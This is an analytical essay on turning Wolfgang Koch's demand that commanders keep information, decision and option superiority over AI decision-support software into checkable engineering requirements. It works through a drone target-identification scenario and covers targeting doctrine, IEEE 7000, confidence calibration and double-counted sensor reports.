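# Information superiority and preserved options as design requirements for human decision makers in AI-assisted military systems

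## AI in military decisions and the origin of the requirement

A military decision support system is software that gathers, fuses, ranks or proposes, and leaves the decision to a person. Armed forces use such systems to identify targets, plan missions and keep track of fighting spread over large areas. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2025) draws on accounts from war zones, which indicate that AI is increasingly part of the many-layered process that leads to the use of force. The commander is the person who formally holds the authority to decide and answers for the decision, but in practice may see too little, have too little time, or have only one real choice left. Wolfgang Koch, who works on information fusion at the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, treated this as an engineering problem in *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems*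 (2022). He wants engineers to guarantee that human decision makers always have "full superiority of information, decision-making, and options of action".

With Airbus and a partner firm, FKIE built a simulation for the planned European Future Combat Air System. It puts the user in the position Koch has in mind, as the operator of a drone that flies ahead of the main force, over ground where military vehicles stand among civilian buildings. On the screen described in *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues, 2023), software has marked four objects in the video as air defence systems. Three buttons under the video let the operator confirm a detection, reject it or refer it for further investigation. A heatmap beside the video highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the classification.

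An earlier mock-up, in the FCAS Forum's *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (2021), labels four objects with percentages of 70, 83, 62 and 65. The operator is looking for the SA-22, a truck that carries rockets and cannon. Its crew may have covered the weapons with a tarpaulin, and many civilian and friendly trucks look much like an SA-22. The SA-22 takes about four to six seconds to launch at a target after acquiring it. The operator has to check as many objects as possible before the enemy detects the operator's drone and shoots it down.

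If the percentages match real hit rates, an operator who confirms all four objects will be wrong about 1.2 of them on average, and has a 23 percent chance of being right about all four if the errors are independent. Rejecting all four is worse for the aircraft behind, since on average 2.8 of the objects are real. Further investigation is the sensible response to a figure like 62 percent, but it takes time the drone may not have.

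### The targeting cycle and mission planning

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides the targeting cycle for targets that emerge at short notice into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the find step, sensors detect something that might be a target. In the fix step, staff point more sensors at it until they know what it is and where it is, precisely enough to permit an attack, and they estimate how long it will stay vulnerable. They then track it, and if they lose it, they have to fix it again or even find it again.

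The "target" step can take the longest. Staff choose the effect they want and a weapon to produce it. They check the planned attack against the law of war, the list of protected sites and the rules of engagement, which are orders on when, where and how force may be used in a given mission. They also estimate the harm to civilians and obtain approval to engage. In the "engage" step, they confirm again that the target is hostile and send the order to whoever operates the weapon. In the last step, "assess", staff use sensors to examine the result and recommend whether to attack again.

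The operator with the four objects is working in the fix step. Approval comes two steps later and may come from somebody else, who then relies on an identification that the operator made in seconds. To speed up the cycle, the Air Force wants staff to carry out steps in parallel where they can. When an armed aircraft detects the target itself, the target and engage steps may also follow without lengthy coordination and approval. Each of these shortcuts can remove an opportunity for a second person to check the identification.

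Under the doctrine, commanders should delegate the authority to engage to the command post with the best information or awareness of the situation, provided it can also speak directly to the weapon's operators. Giving authority to the best-informed party works well while that party is a person. Once software holds more of the relevant data than anyone at the command post, either authority gradually passes to the software or somebody has to bring the information back to the people. Koch's requirement is that the information be brought back to the people.

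When there is time to plan, the cycle is slower and needs more approvals. *AJP-3.9*, NATO's joint targeting doctrine, divides it into six phases. The commander sets objectives and guidance; staff develop and validate targets; they analyse which capabilities could lawfully produce the desired effect; the commander approves a prioritised list; subordinate commands plan and carry out the missions; and staff assess the result. NATO makes commanders responsible for targeting, with lawyers as advisers, and wants formal records of how commanders reached their decisions.

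Mission planning turns such a list into a course of action, a candidate plan for reaching the objective that specifies the aircraft, route, timing and reserves. Decision support is used in this work too. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report that the US Army has for several years tried generative AI in planning events and command exercises, while its effect on how people think and decide remains unexplored. Seconds matter less here than in the case of the four trucks, but problems can be harder to notice. A commander who picks one of three drafted plans chooses only among those three and may never learn which others were feasible.

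### The observe-orient-decide-act loop

Writers on military AI usually describe these decisions with a second scheme, the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). It comes from the American fighter pilot and strategist John Boyd, whose briefings appear in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, Boyd spoke of "operating inside" an opponent's loop by the mid-1970s, still described it as a straight sequence in 1989, and sketched it only in the early 1990s. The two schemes are compatible. A slide in the FCAS Forum's *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021) lays the loop over the six steps from find to assess, and Koch (2024) adds a second A, for "assess", at the end.

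HCSS (2025), a Dutch strategic studies centre, reads Boyd's later briefings as placing the advantage in orientation, the layered process of making sense of what one observes through experience, culture, analysis and learning. On this reading, a side wins by disrupting its opponent's orientation, which speed alone does not do. This differs from the common view that whoever completes the loop first wins.

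This matters for decision support because software is taking over orientation. By the time the operator looks at the first truck, the software has already labeled it an SA-22. INSS's *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, from the US National Defense University, describes the same general trend, in which time for decisions shrinks and machines increasingly mediate orientation. JAPCC's *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* warns that an emphasis on rapid action can worsen the effects of faulty observation and orientation. It also expresses doubt that a model of one pilot fighting another scales up to a whole campaign.

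A writer in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's journal, goes further and argues that the loop is turning into a one-way "predict-act" vector, without the feedback that let a loop correct itself. Nobody has measured how far this change has gone in armed forces, but it is a risk to watch for. An operator who confirms each box because the next one is waiting has left the orienting to the software.

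### In, on and out of the loop

People who debate human control classify systems by where the person stands in relation to this loop. Osswald and colleagues give the usual definitions. With a human in the loop, a person makes the decisions and acts. With a human on the loop, the system decides and acts while a person monitors it and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system decides and acts, and no one can intervene.

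These definitions cover who performs a step, but not what the person knows, whether a refusal would count, or what else the person could have done. All three can easily change without changing the label. If the drone operator loses the heatmap and the video and sees only four coloured boxes with four percentages, the operator still presses the buttons, and so is still in the loop, but has almost no information. If the pictures are restored but headquarters overrules every rejection of an object marked above 60 percent, the reject button stays on the screen but has no effect, because all four objects are above 60 percent. If the operator has both the pictures and the authority but the drone arrives so late that the jets are already within range, the operator may know everything and be free to refuse, but has no meaningful alternative.

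Koch also finds the vocabulary of the loop too narrow. In a December 2021 essay for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, Koch objected to an official text on unmanned aircraft under which the possibility of immediate operator intervention "must be ensured at all times". Koch considers this wording misleading because fully automated weapons on unmanned platforms may be justifiable and in some situations necessary. Koch proposes "accountable responsibility" instead, meaning that the design of the whole system must ensure that a distinct "somebody" is always responsible, whether or not that person is watching at the moment of the strike.

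Other German engineers keep to the older formula. Anneken, Burkart and colleagues (2025) write that the human in the loop in military applications shall still be "the final and sole decision-maker". The two positions lead to the same conclusion about the four trucks. They differ when a commander sets limits in advance and software fires within them without further approval. Koch can accept this, but a strict reading of Anneken and colleagues rules it out. Koch's standard therefore requires the person to be in command of the matter, not merely present in the loop, but does not require them to be there when the software fires.

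### Cognitive and volitive assistance

Koch divides the software that helps a commander into two kinds, according to whether it works before or after the decision.

Cognitive assistance helps people perceive and understand a military situation. It fuses data from sensors, observers and the mission itself into a situation picture, a combined display of what is known, estimated and unknown. The boxes around the four trucks are an example. Volitive assistance (from the Latin for "will") turns a person's overall decision into long chains of commands that machines execute automatically to collect data, control subsystems or produce an effect on a target. For example, when a commander orders the destruction of an SA-22, software might assign two drones, route them, time their arrival and switch on a jammer.

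Koch judges a situation picture by its "truth", defined as a match between awareness and the actual situation, and choices by their "goodness", a match between the choices made and the norms that apply to them. On this account, a machine can be neither responsible nor irresponsible, because it is "something", and only a "somebody" can perceive and act in the full sense of the words. Koch therefore concludes in the 2024 essay that handing a subordinate decision to a machine is itself always a human decision, for which a human is responsible.

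The division is useful because the two kinds fail differently. A cognitive fault gives the commander a false picture, such as a grain truck labeled as an SA-22. In a volitive fault, the commander's decision is sound but the system carries out something the commander did not intend. Much decision support falls between the two. Software that ranks targets or drafts courses of action suggests what the commander should choose, rather than describing the situation or carrying out a decision. Koch fills part of this gap with another kind of assistance, which checks options against the rules of engagement. A commander's freedom of choice is most at risk in the rest of the gap.

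### Koch's three tasks and their German background

In the 2021 essay, Koch asked how ethical, legal and social compliance can be guaranteed, and derived two research questions: how people can remain intellectually and morally the masters of their tools, and which design principles make responsible use of AI easier. The 2022 paper starts from a different question, how to decide well according to what one recognises as true, and sets three tasks for systems engineering to work towards an answer.

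1. Design AI-based automation so that people are mentally and emotionally able to master each situation.
2. Identify technical design principles that make the responsible use of AI in defence easier.
3. Guarantee that human decision makers always have full superiority of information, decision-making and options of action.

The word "emotionally" in the first task is deliberate. Koch wants soldiers to experience the stress of such decisions in simulations that are as realistic as possible before they face it in the air. The second task is a research programme that could go on indefinitely. The third, unlike the others, requires a guarantee that "always" holds. It also depends on the meaning of "superiority", a word that armed forces normally use for an advantage over the enemy. Later in the paper, Koch links the first task to cognitive assistance and a shorter version of the third to volitive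 assistance, so the guarantee applies mainly to the software that executes.

Koch traces this demand to the founding ideas of the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces created in the 1950s in conscious opposition to the Wehrmacht. Under their leadership philosophy, *Innere Führung* or "leadership from within", superiors set the goals, usually with a time frame and the forces to be used. Subordinates decide how to achieve these goals and report back so that superiors can make corrections. Accordingly, the current *Concept of the Bundeswehr*, from 2018, names "the personal responsibility of decision-makers and the implementation of their will" as marks of military leadership. Koch quotes the second half of that phrase to explain the purpose of volitive assistance software.

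The other source is Wolf von Baudissin (1907–1993), the general who did most to shape this philosophy. He argued that the more lethal and far-reaching weapons become, the more the people behind them must "know what they are doing", and he feared that a soldier without moral commitments would become a "mere functionary of violence". But in 1957 he welcomed automation because it would free human intelligence for work suited to human beings, and Koch hopes AI will do the same. In *How Can Responsible AI Be Implemented?*, Koch and Keisinger also quote Baudissin's remark that technical progress has left the superior "largely dependent on the judgment of his specialists".

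Koch infers from these texts that AI sharpens an old problem for armed forces rather than creating a new one. This is only partly convincing. Baudissin's superior depended on specialists, but could call them in, ask how sure they were, and hold them to their answers. Koch's own account of responsibility depends on this kind of questioning. The word comes from the courtroom, where a person has to answer a judge's questions about what he or she did. Software cannot be held responsible in the specialist's place. The commander alone has to answer for the strike on the third truck, including the 62 percent figure, and can do so honestly only if he or she could first find out what the figure was based on, refuse, and do something else.

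## Turning the phrase into requirements that can be checked

Koch wrote the sentence for engineers, but no engineer could yet prove that a system complies with it. The texts differ on what people must be superior in. "Superiority" also has a settled military meaning, which is an advantage over the enemy, and no test can confirm "full" or "always".

### The wording and its variants

The abstract of Koch's 2022 paper includes decision-making in the guarantee, but a later version in the same paper covers only "information and the options of action". In the 2024 essay, Koch restored decision-making but replaced options with "execution of action" and softened "always" to "still". Koch does not explain these changes. They may just be loose drafting, but an engineer would build a different system from each version.

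Without decision authority, the operator above the four trucks may have a reject button that does nothing. The loss of options is harder to notice. Suppose planning software compares two hundred routes for the jets and shows the commander one. The commander can study the route, approve it and halt the flight at any moment, and so has information, decision authority and control of execution. But if there is no time to plan another route, rejecting this one means calling off the mission. Most commanders would probably approve it, in which case the software has in effect chosen the route.

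The newer wording mentions execution, which neither of the 2022 versions does. "Execution of action" covers the volitive faults in which software does something the commander did not order. A specification therefore needs all four terms: information, decision authority, options and execution.

Later in the 2024 essay, Koch wants software to check instantly which conceivable options are lawful and to calculate the likely consequences of each, including the uncertainties. The 2022 paper similarly calls for "identification of responsible options to act", along with situational awareness, plausible proposals and resilience against failure or attack. In both, software supplies the options and a person picks one. This falls short of superiority because the software also determines which options are left out.

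### Superiority over whom

In the second half of the 1990s, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put information superiority at the centre of their plans. They defined it as the ability to collect, process and distribute an uninterrupted flow of information while exploiting or denying an adversary's ability to do the same. By 2000 they had added that the advantage matters only when a force turns it into better knowledge and decisions.

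Tolk and Kunde (2010) also treat information superiority as a means to command superiority, with no value of its own. Their paper, in *Decision Support Systems*, summarises about five years of studies for the German defence ministry (BMVg). The ministry still describes the military benefit of AI as superiority in information, command and effect.

Koch also uses the word in this sense. According to the 2022 paper, "information superiority in complex situations" and fast "decision dominance" decide whether a mission succeeds. The same word therefore means both beating an enemy and keeping command of one's own software, and these aims can conflict. A force that lets software attack based on data no person has looked at may well act faster than its enemy. A supplier could call that information superiority, although the people in charge have lost command of their own software.

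Koch's German texts use different words for superiority over an enemy and for people's control of their tools. In a chapter in Rogg, Scheidt and von Schubert (2020), *Ethische Herausforderungen digitalen Wandels in bewaffneten Konflikten*, Koch calls the advantage over an enemy *Informationsüberlegenheit*, literally "information superiority". For people and their tools, Koch asks how we can remain *gewachsen*, "a match for" them, and demands *Beherrschbarkeit*, or controllability. *Beherrschbarkeit* returns in Koch's article in Färber, Singer and colleagues (2022), *Künstlich-intelligente Maschinen*, a special issue for German lawyers. In *Verantwortung und Künstliche Intelligenz*, Koch writes of people who *souverän beherrschen* such machines, or confidently master them. Being "a match for" something is a more modest goal than superiority, and in that essay Koch also uses the phrase for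 standing up to heavily armed opponents.

Superiority could also mean that people have authority over the machine, but it cannot mean that they have more information than the software. In the 2020 chapter, Koch justifies cognitive assistance on the grounds that data arrive in quantities no person could process unaided, and adds that nobody knows how neural networks reach their results. Koch and Grohs (2023), in *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS*, say that AI is too complex to understand fully. In the 2024 essay, Koch calls full explainability an "unfulfillable promise".

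The remaining reading is mastery of one's own system, meaning that a commander can call up what the software used, overrule the software and direct it. This fits both the German texts and the purpose of the sentence. German officials already use "sovereignty", which might seem the better English word, for something else. *KI-Souveränität der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2026), a study by the Universitäten der Bundeswehr Hamburg und München written at the defence ministry's request with FKIE's participation, is about the sovereignty of the German state in AI. A contract would do better to avoid both words and describe what the commander must be able to do.

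Koch would probably object to separating the two aims so strictly. *Ethik und Militär*'s interview with him and the retired air force general Ansgar Rieks is titled *If you do without superior technologies you forgo the ability to act in an ethically responsible way*. This is partly right, because a drone that can identify trucks from further away gives its operator more time to think. But an air force can also gain time by removing the operator's check, and a requirement has to distinguish between these two ways of gaining time.

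### What "full" can mean

In the 2022 paper, Koch narrows the word by requiring that the operator be able to query "all technical information from the system that is relevant" to justifying the targeting process. This is much easier to check, since the operator only has to be able to ask for the information, not read all of it. But "relevant" is still too vague for an engineer, who needs to know which information, for whom, and within what time.

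More information is not always better. A screen that showed the drone operator every radar return would meet a literal reading of "full" but be useless. Tolk and Kunde observed that the commander's main problem used to be getting information and is now finding the right piece in a huge amount of it. They wanted commanders and staff to receive "the information they need in the form they need it".

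Koch's chapter in Rogg and colleagues distinguishes five levels of information in such a system. The lowest two, received signals and signal processing, usually stay hidden from decision makers. Above them are the individual objects, then the way objects act together or against each other, and finally the mission. The drone operator needs the object level, while the commander of the jets needs the mission level and a way to get from there to the evidence on the third truck. Raw signals matter mainly to technicians, and to investigators after a wrong strike, so the system has to store them but need not show them during the flight.

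Koch adds that nobody can act responsibly without reliably knowing the limits of their knowledge. If a map shows nothing in a wood, the wood may be empty, or no sensor may have looked there. A full situation picture has to show which is true.

The time limit depends on the situation. According to Koch and Grohs, the crew of an SA-22 needs about five minutes to make it ready to fire, but a ready one needs only the four to six seconds mentioned earlier. An evidence window that takes 20 seconds to open is acceptable in the first case but too slow in the second. A requirement should therefore measure time against the latest decision time, the last moment when an option can still be chosen.

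"Full" superiority of decision-making raises a similar problem, because no commander can take every small decision. A specification should list the decisions it reserves for people, and choose them by their consequences. Tolk and Kunde report a NATO classification that sorts decisions by their structure and ignores what happens if they are wrong. A machine could take simple decisions, for which "to know is to decide". Automatable decisions are similar, except that the necessary knowledge is not available yet. Complex decisions belong to people. On this scheme the strike on the third truck looks automatable, because if the commander has already ordered the destruction of every SA-22, all that remains is to find out whether the truck is one.

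### How engineers write and verify requirements

Engineers usually write a requirement as a single sentence, with the word "shall" to mark it as binding. The sentence states which system must do what, under which conditions, and how well. It should contain only one demand, because otherwise a system could meet part of it. "The system shall provide full information" does not work as a requirement, because two honest inspectors could disagree about whether a system meets it.

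A button for stopping an attack can illustrate the four common methods of verification. In an inspection, an engineer checks the drawings and software settings to see whether every console has the button. In an analysis, the engineer calculates how long the command will take to reach the weapon, using the delays in the radio link and the computers. In a demonstration, somebody presses the button in a simulator and the drone turns away. In a test, instruments record the delay over many runs, some under jamming, and the engineer compares the results with a limit.

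*Value-Based Engineering und Standardisierung von KI im Bereich Verteidigung* (Koch, 2023) describes a certification procedure in which the developer explains the product and its development to an authority, identifies the risks of unforeseen behaviour, and derives functional and then technical requirements to reduce them. The procedure ends with verification and validation. Verification only checks a system against its requirements, while validation checks whether the system works in use and may show that the requirements were wrong.

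According to Koch, AI makes this difficult because often nobody has specified the expected behaviour and nobody can interpret the model. Programmers can check ordinary software piece by piece, but in practice they cannot check data that way. In deep learning, they can define and test properties such as robustness only for the model as a whole.

Most of what the guarantee demands concerns the parts around the model, which engineers can check with ordinary methods. They can test whether the operator can open the evidence, whether a rejection takes effect, and whether the attack stops on command. But the model that labels a truck as an SA-22 needs statistical testing, which will always produce an error rate.

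Koch's article in Färber and colleagues lists what a developer should prove before an AI-assisted military system is approved, including predictable behaviour, insensitivity to unknown influences, adaptation to changing conditions, and gradual rather than sudden loss of performance. Apart from explainability, which Koch demands for critical components, these are all properties of the machine, so a system could have every one of them and still leave its operator with only one option.

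### Deriving requirements from values with IEEE 7000

IEEE, the international engineering association, has a standard for turning moral demands into technical requirements, now designated ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. Koch's slides on the standard include material by Sarah Spiekermann of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, who teaches the method as "value-based engineering".

The project team first studies where people will use the system and consults those it affects directly or indirectly, including critics. It identifies the values at stake by asking about consequences, character and duties, and by drawing on a philosophical or spiritual tradition of the region. The organisation's leaders then select the core values they would want to become universal and are willing to endorse publicly. The team keeps a register of these values, the likely threats to them and the level of control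 chosen for each threat, so auditors can later follow its reasoning. Finally, it derives "ethical value quality requirements" for each core value.

To get from a value to a number, one first identifies a quality that reveals the value, then measures the physical or technical basis of that quality. In Spiekermann's example of a tree, the core value is vitality. Intact bark reveals it, and the physical basis of that quality is a certain hardness of the wood. For the drone operator, the core value might be responsibility. The operator's ability to question a detection reveals it, and the technical basis of that ability is a window that shows the evidence within two seconds.

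The German working group on responsible technology for FCAS, to which Koch belongs, has studied the standard closely. It held a workshop with Spiekermann in February 2021, and its timeline includes a three-day training course in March 2023. But at its meeting in Berlin on 31 March 2023, the group heard reasons why the standard might not fully apply to FCAS. The FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023) do not record those reasons, but note that the standard was originally meant for non-military applications.

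Some of the ten principles on Koch's slides suggest possible reasons. An air strike affects enemy soldiers and civilians near the target, whom a project team can hardly invite to a workshop. Under the standard, organisations should publish their value priorities, but an air force has to keep secret how its software picks out targets. Organisations should also avoid partners and services that they cannot control or inspect, which is hard in a programme that France, Germany and Spain share. A company may decide on ethical grounds not to invest in a product, but in defence, governments and parliaments have much of the say in such decisions.

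None of this affects the core of the method, the chain from value to quality to measurable property. The difficulty is finding out which values matter and to whom. As one possible answer, Koch and Grohs ask on a slide whether the Ethical AI Demonstrator could serve as a "value elicitation process". Soldiers would use it and discover what they lack. This would bring in the operators' experience but still leave out the civilians.

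### What the European Defence Agency adds

The human factors annex to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) describes a case in which the guarantee cannot hold throughout. An operator is defending a position against armoured personnel carriers. Her explosive drone can track a vehicle and hit it without her if jamming cuts the link. Its software cannot tell friend from foe, because both sides use similar vehicles and the drone has little computing power. She therefore keeps the autonomous mode off while she flies over her own troops. Near the enemy, she switches it on and confirms the target. The picture cuts out several hundred metres before impact, and she can no longer see the target or abort the attack. A teammate watching through another drone tells her that the attack succeeded.

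"Always" is false for those last few hundred metres, and no display can change that. The agency's working group concludes that people have to settle the rules of engagement and the drone's recovery actions beforehand, an approach it calls "human-before-the-loop". A requirement must therefore state when the guarantee ends and what the operator must know by then. According to the annex, this operator would have needed an estimate of how likely the drone was to hit a fast vehicle in a cloud of dust. She would also have needed to know which mode the drone was in, when she could take back control, and whether a drone that lost its target would look for the same vehicle or choose another.

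The agency's annex also says that verification and validation "can and should include the human operator". One goal is calibrated trust, meaning that the user trusts the system as much as it deserves. Testing the equipment alone cannot measure this, because it also depends on the person. The annex also warns that new software versions may behave differently. Test results for one version therefore do not automatically hold for the next, and a specification should say which updates require new tests.

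### An example in five statements

The following requirements are for the drone operator with the four possible SA-22s. All the numbers are illustrative, and a real project would have to derive its own from its missions, weapons and rules.

| Part | Requirement | Measure and threshold | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | For each object that it marks as a target, the system shall show on request the image, the contribution of each sensor and the age of the data. | Time from request to complete display: at most 2 seconds for every object | Demonstration in the simulator |
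| Information | The system shall state a confidence for each marked object that matches how often such detections are correct. | Gap between stated confidence and observed hit rate: at most 5 percentage points in each band of 10 | Test on labeled recordings that the developer has not used for training |
| Decision authority | The system shall let only a named person with authority to engage reverse an operator's rejection. | Other accounts or automatic functions able to reverse it: none | Inspection of access rights and software settings |
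| Options | The system shall present targets early enough to leave at least one feasible option other than attack. | Time until the last such option lapses: at least 60 seconds in 95 percent of simulated missions | Analysis by simulation |
| Execution | While the data link holds, the system shall cancel an approved attack on command, up to a point of no return that it displays before approval. | Commands that take longer than 1 second: none in 300 trials | Test, including trials under jamming |

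The thresholds depend on each other. If the evidence takes two seconds to open and the operator looks at it for ten, four objects take 48 seconds, which is why the requirement on options specifies 60. Without that minute, the system could pass the first requirement and still leave the operator no time to use the evidence. A drone within reach of an SA-22 that is ready to fire may not survive that long. Engineers would have to give it sensors that work from outside the rockets' range, which Koch and Grohs put at 20 to 40 kilometres, or have it send back its pictures before the jets have to commit.

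The requirement on confidence may take the most labeled data to check. Suppose the true hit rate in one band is 65 percent. With 350 labeled objects, chance can move the observed rate by about five points in either direction (at 95 percent confidence), as much as the whole permitted gap. Halving that uncertainty takes four times as many objects, or 1,400 in a single band. Koch points out in a 2020 chapter that military applications usually lack enough representative data even for training.

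Replacing the numbers with words would make the requirement easier to meet but much weaker. The 2022 paper cites a military reporting scale on which "possibly" means under 30 percent, "likely" 30 to 90 and "probable" over 90. All four objects in the mock-up, rated 62 to 83 percent, would be labelled "likely", so the operator could no longer tell which one to check first.

Testing can put an upper limit on how often the stop command fails, but no number of trials can show that it always works. If none of the 300 trials fails, engineers can be 95 percent confident that the command fails less than once in a hundred times under the same conditions, because a system with a one percent failure rate would get through 300 trials without a failure only about 5 percent of the time. To show a rate below one in ten thousand with the same confidence, they would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

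Deciding which failure rate is acceptable is also not a technical question. Koch notes that a probability threshold for classifying people as combatants might imply that attacking two civilians in a hundred attacks is acceptable. Someone who can be held accountable for that failure rate should therefore sign the specification, not only the engineer who can measure it.

The system could meet all five requirements even if the operator confirmed all four boxes without opening the evidence. To catch this, the project would need the kind of measure the European Defence Agency has in mind, which tests the operator and the system together. For example, evaluators could run a simulated mission with civilian trucks that the software has wrongly marked as SA-22s, and count how many the operators reject in the time they have.

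## Information: what the commander must be able to see and question

The software discards nearly everything the sensors recorded before it displays a box marked 62 percent around a truck. Some of this filtering is unavoidable. *On Digital Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (Koch, 2021) shows an hour of data from a long-range radar watching two pairs of fighter aircraft practise air combat. Many of the echoes are false, many real ones are missing, and nobody could find the aircraft without help. An algorithm called multiple hypothesis tracking turned the same data into clean flight paths.

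Such an algorithm keeps several explanations of the dots at once, each assigning them to aircraft or noise in a different way, and drops the less likely ones as new data arrive. The finished picture usually shows only the most likely explanation. If another was almost as likely, the commander is looking at a guess that resembles an observation. The commander needs to know that there was a close alternative and what it was. Access to the raw dots would not provide this.

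### From sensor to screen

Information is first lost through limits in sensor coverage. Suppose there is an even chance that an SA-22 launcher is hidden in a certain wood. If no sensor has searched the wood, the chance stays at 50 percent. If a camera that would find a launcher under those trees three times in ten returns an empty image, the chance falls to 41 percent. With a sensor that would find it nine times in ten, the chance falls to 9 percent. The system therefore has to record whether a sensor searched an area, when it did so, and how likely it was to find something there.

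Fusion combines reports from different sensors and times. A truck driving at 50 kilometres an hour covers 2.5 kilometres in three minutes, so an old radar contact and a new camera image may belong to different trucks even if the screen shows one symbol. The system has to keep the source and age of each report used to create the symbol.

The software also has to show when sensor reports disagree. Suppose a camera image favours an SA-22 by four to one, but the absence of radar signals favours an ordinary truck by the same ratio. Starting from even odds, the two reports cancel out and the software displays 50 percent, the same figure it would display for a truck that no sensor had examined. But the truck with contradictory reports may be a decoy, or an SA-22 with its radar switched off, so the operator has a good reason to look at it again.

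Classification replaces the evidence with a label from a fixed list. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, gives an example from a submarine's periscope. The software gave a whaler a score of 28 percent for "training ship", which the white paper counts as a rather civilian class, and 20 percent for "patrol boat". The developers had taken the classes from a database of fighting ships, and whalers were apparently not among them. A system should keep the runner-up labels and the original image, and be able to report that an object fits none of its labels.

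A ranked list hides whatever falls below its cutoff. In another of the white paper's scenarios, an airborne sensor detects a group of people on foot and a fast vehicle near a military camp. Close-up cameras later show that the people are children playing and the vehicle is a truck carrying armed men. Software that ranked threats by the number of people approaching would have put the children first. An officer should be able to see how the software ranks objects, how many it has left out, and what the list looks like under a different criterion.

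The display can lose information that every earlier step has kept. If it shows all objects above 60 percent in red, objects at 62 and 83 percent look the same. The officer at the camp may also learn something by radio that the software does not have. Unless the officer can enter that information, the picture stays wrong for everyone else.

### One report counted twice

Fusion software can combine reports with Bayes' rule. It starts with the odds that a truck is an SA-22 and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each report, which is how many times more often such a report comes from an SA-22 than from another truck:

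posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of report 1 × likelihood ratio of report 2 × …

The multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent once one knows what the truck is.

For example, a drone's software might start with a prior probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1, that an SA-22 is at a given position. A report from the drone's camera with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds to 4 to 1 and the probability to 4/5, or 0.80. The drone sends this report to a ground station, which adds it to its own situation picture. A minute later, the network delivers a message to the drone that the ground station's picture shows an SA-22 at that position. If the software treats the message as a new report with a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds rise to 16 to 1 and the probability to 16/17, or 0.94. After another round trip, the probability would be 0.98.

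The confidence shown on the screen has risen, although nobody has looked at the truck again. Of a hundred such identifications, 20 are wrong, but the screen now implies that only six are. On the reporting scale that Koch cites, the identification has moved from "likely" to "probable". Engineers call this error "data incest", and Koch lists it among the causes of false situation pictures.

A provenance record prevents the same observation from being counted twice. Each observation gets a permanent identifier, and every later message lists the identifiers of the observations it is based on, with the sensor, time and processing steps for each. If the ground station sends the drone a message based only on observation 17, which came from the drone's own camera, the drone's software has already counted that observation and leaves the probability at 0.80. If the message is also based on observation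 23, from another aircraft's radar, the software multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of observation 23 alone. This works only if the ground station sends a separate likelihood ratio for each observation. If it sends only a fused probability of 0.80, later recipients cannot remove the contribution of the repeated observation.

An intelligence service may refuse to name its source, but a number that reveals nothing about the source can still identify the observation. The software only has to detect that two messages are based on the same observation.

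Identifiers will not reveal every form of dependence. Two analysts who study the same photograph may file separate reports, which will look independent if the records begin with the analysts. Two drones that run the same classification model may misidentify the same grain truck as an SA-22 for the same reason. Records should therefore trace each report to the original image and include the model version.

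When the origin of two reports is unknown, engineers can combine them more cautiously by raising each likelihood ratio to a power, with the powers adding up to one. With two ratios of 4 and powers of one half, the product is 2 × 2 = 4, and the probability stays at 0.80. But two independent reports also produce only 0.80 under this rule, when the correct probability is 0.94. Good records of where reports came from help the operator avoid both overconfidence and wasted evidence.

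### When a confidence figure can be trusted

Even without double counting, 0.80 is useful only if about 80 of 100 objects with that figure turn out to be what the label claims. This match between stated confidence and the observed rate of being right is called calibration. One common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the software's N detections into bands by stated confidence and compute

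ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|

where n_b is the number of detections in band b, a_b is the share of them that were right, and c_b is their average stated confidence.

Suppose a test has 200 detections, grouped into bands by the software's stated confidence. In one band of 100, the software assigns an average confidence of 65 percent and is right 52 times, a gap of 13 points. In a band of 60, it assigns 75 percent and is right 45 times, so there is no gap. In a band of 40, it assigns 85 percent and is right 26 times, a gap of 20 points. The average gap, weighted by the number of detections in each band, is 10.5 points. The example requirement on confidence limits the gap in each band separately because the average doesn't show that the gap is largest where the software is most confident.

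Testers also need to check how well the software separates SA-22s from other trucks, which a low error does not guarantee. If 30 percent of all trucks in the test are SA-22s, software that puts "30 percent" on every truck has an error of zero but does not help the operator.

The bigger problem is that calibration depends on where and when people use the system. Suppose the system passed the developer's test on recordings in which half of the trucks were SA-22s. For an image with a likelihood ratio of 4, it correctly showed a probability of 80 percent. If the drone then flies over a region where only one truck in ten is an SA-22, the screen still shows 80 percent for the same image. But the prior odds there are 1 to 9, so the true odds are 4 to 9, and only 31 percent of trucks with such an image are SA-22s. An operator who confirms them all will be wrong more than two times in three.

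Fog, snow or a tarpaulin can also change the likelihood ratio, as can an enemy who learns from the first strikes and hides launchers differently. If nobody has checked a confidence figure under the conditions of use, it may still help the operator decide which truck to examine first, but a commander cannot use it to predict how many strikes will be wrong. The display should therefore show the conditions in which testers checked the figure, and mark it as unverified outside them.

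### Koch's failure classes and reflective assistance

Koch's 2022 paper lists the ways such systems fail. Data may lose integrity through faulty sensors, programming errors, misused training data or double counting. Algorithms may generate nonexistent objects or have blind spots for real ones. Adversaries may take over sensors or subsystems. People may misuse a system, refuse to use it or trust it blindly, which Koch notes is a problem with automation in general. The table applies these types of failure to the drone operator, with illustrative examples and countermeasures.

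| Failure | Example | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted data | The camera's clock is two minutes slow, so the software matches its images to the wrong radar contacts. | Regular checks of each sensor against known landmarks and a common clock |
| Objects that do not exist | The software marks the shadow of a barn as an SA-22. | The original image and a different type of sensor |
| Blind spots | An SA-22 under a tarpaulin gets no box. | A map of the searched areas and the chance of detection in each |
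| Hostile deception | The enemy takes over a ground sensor and sends false positions. | Disagreement with sensors that the enemy does not control |
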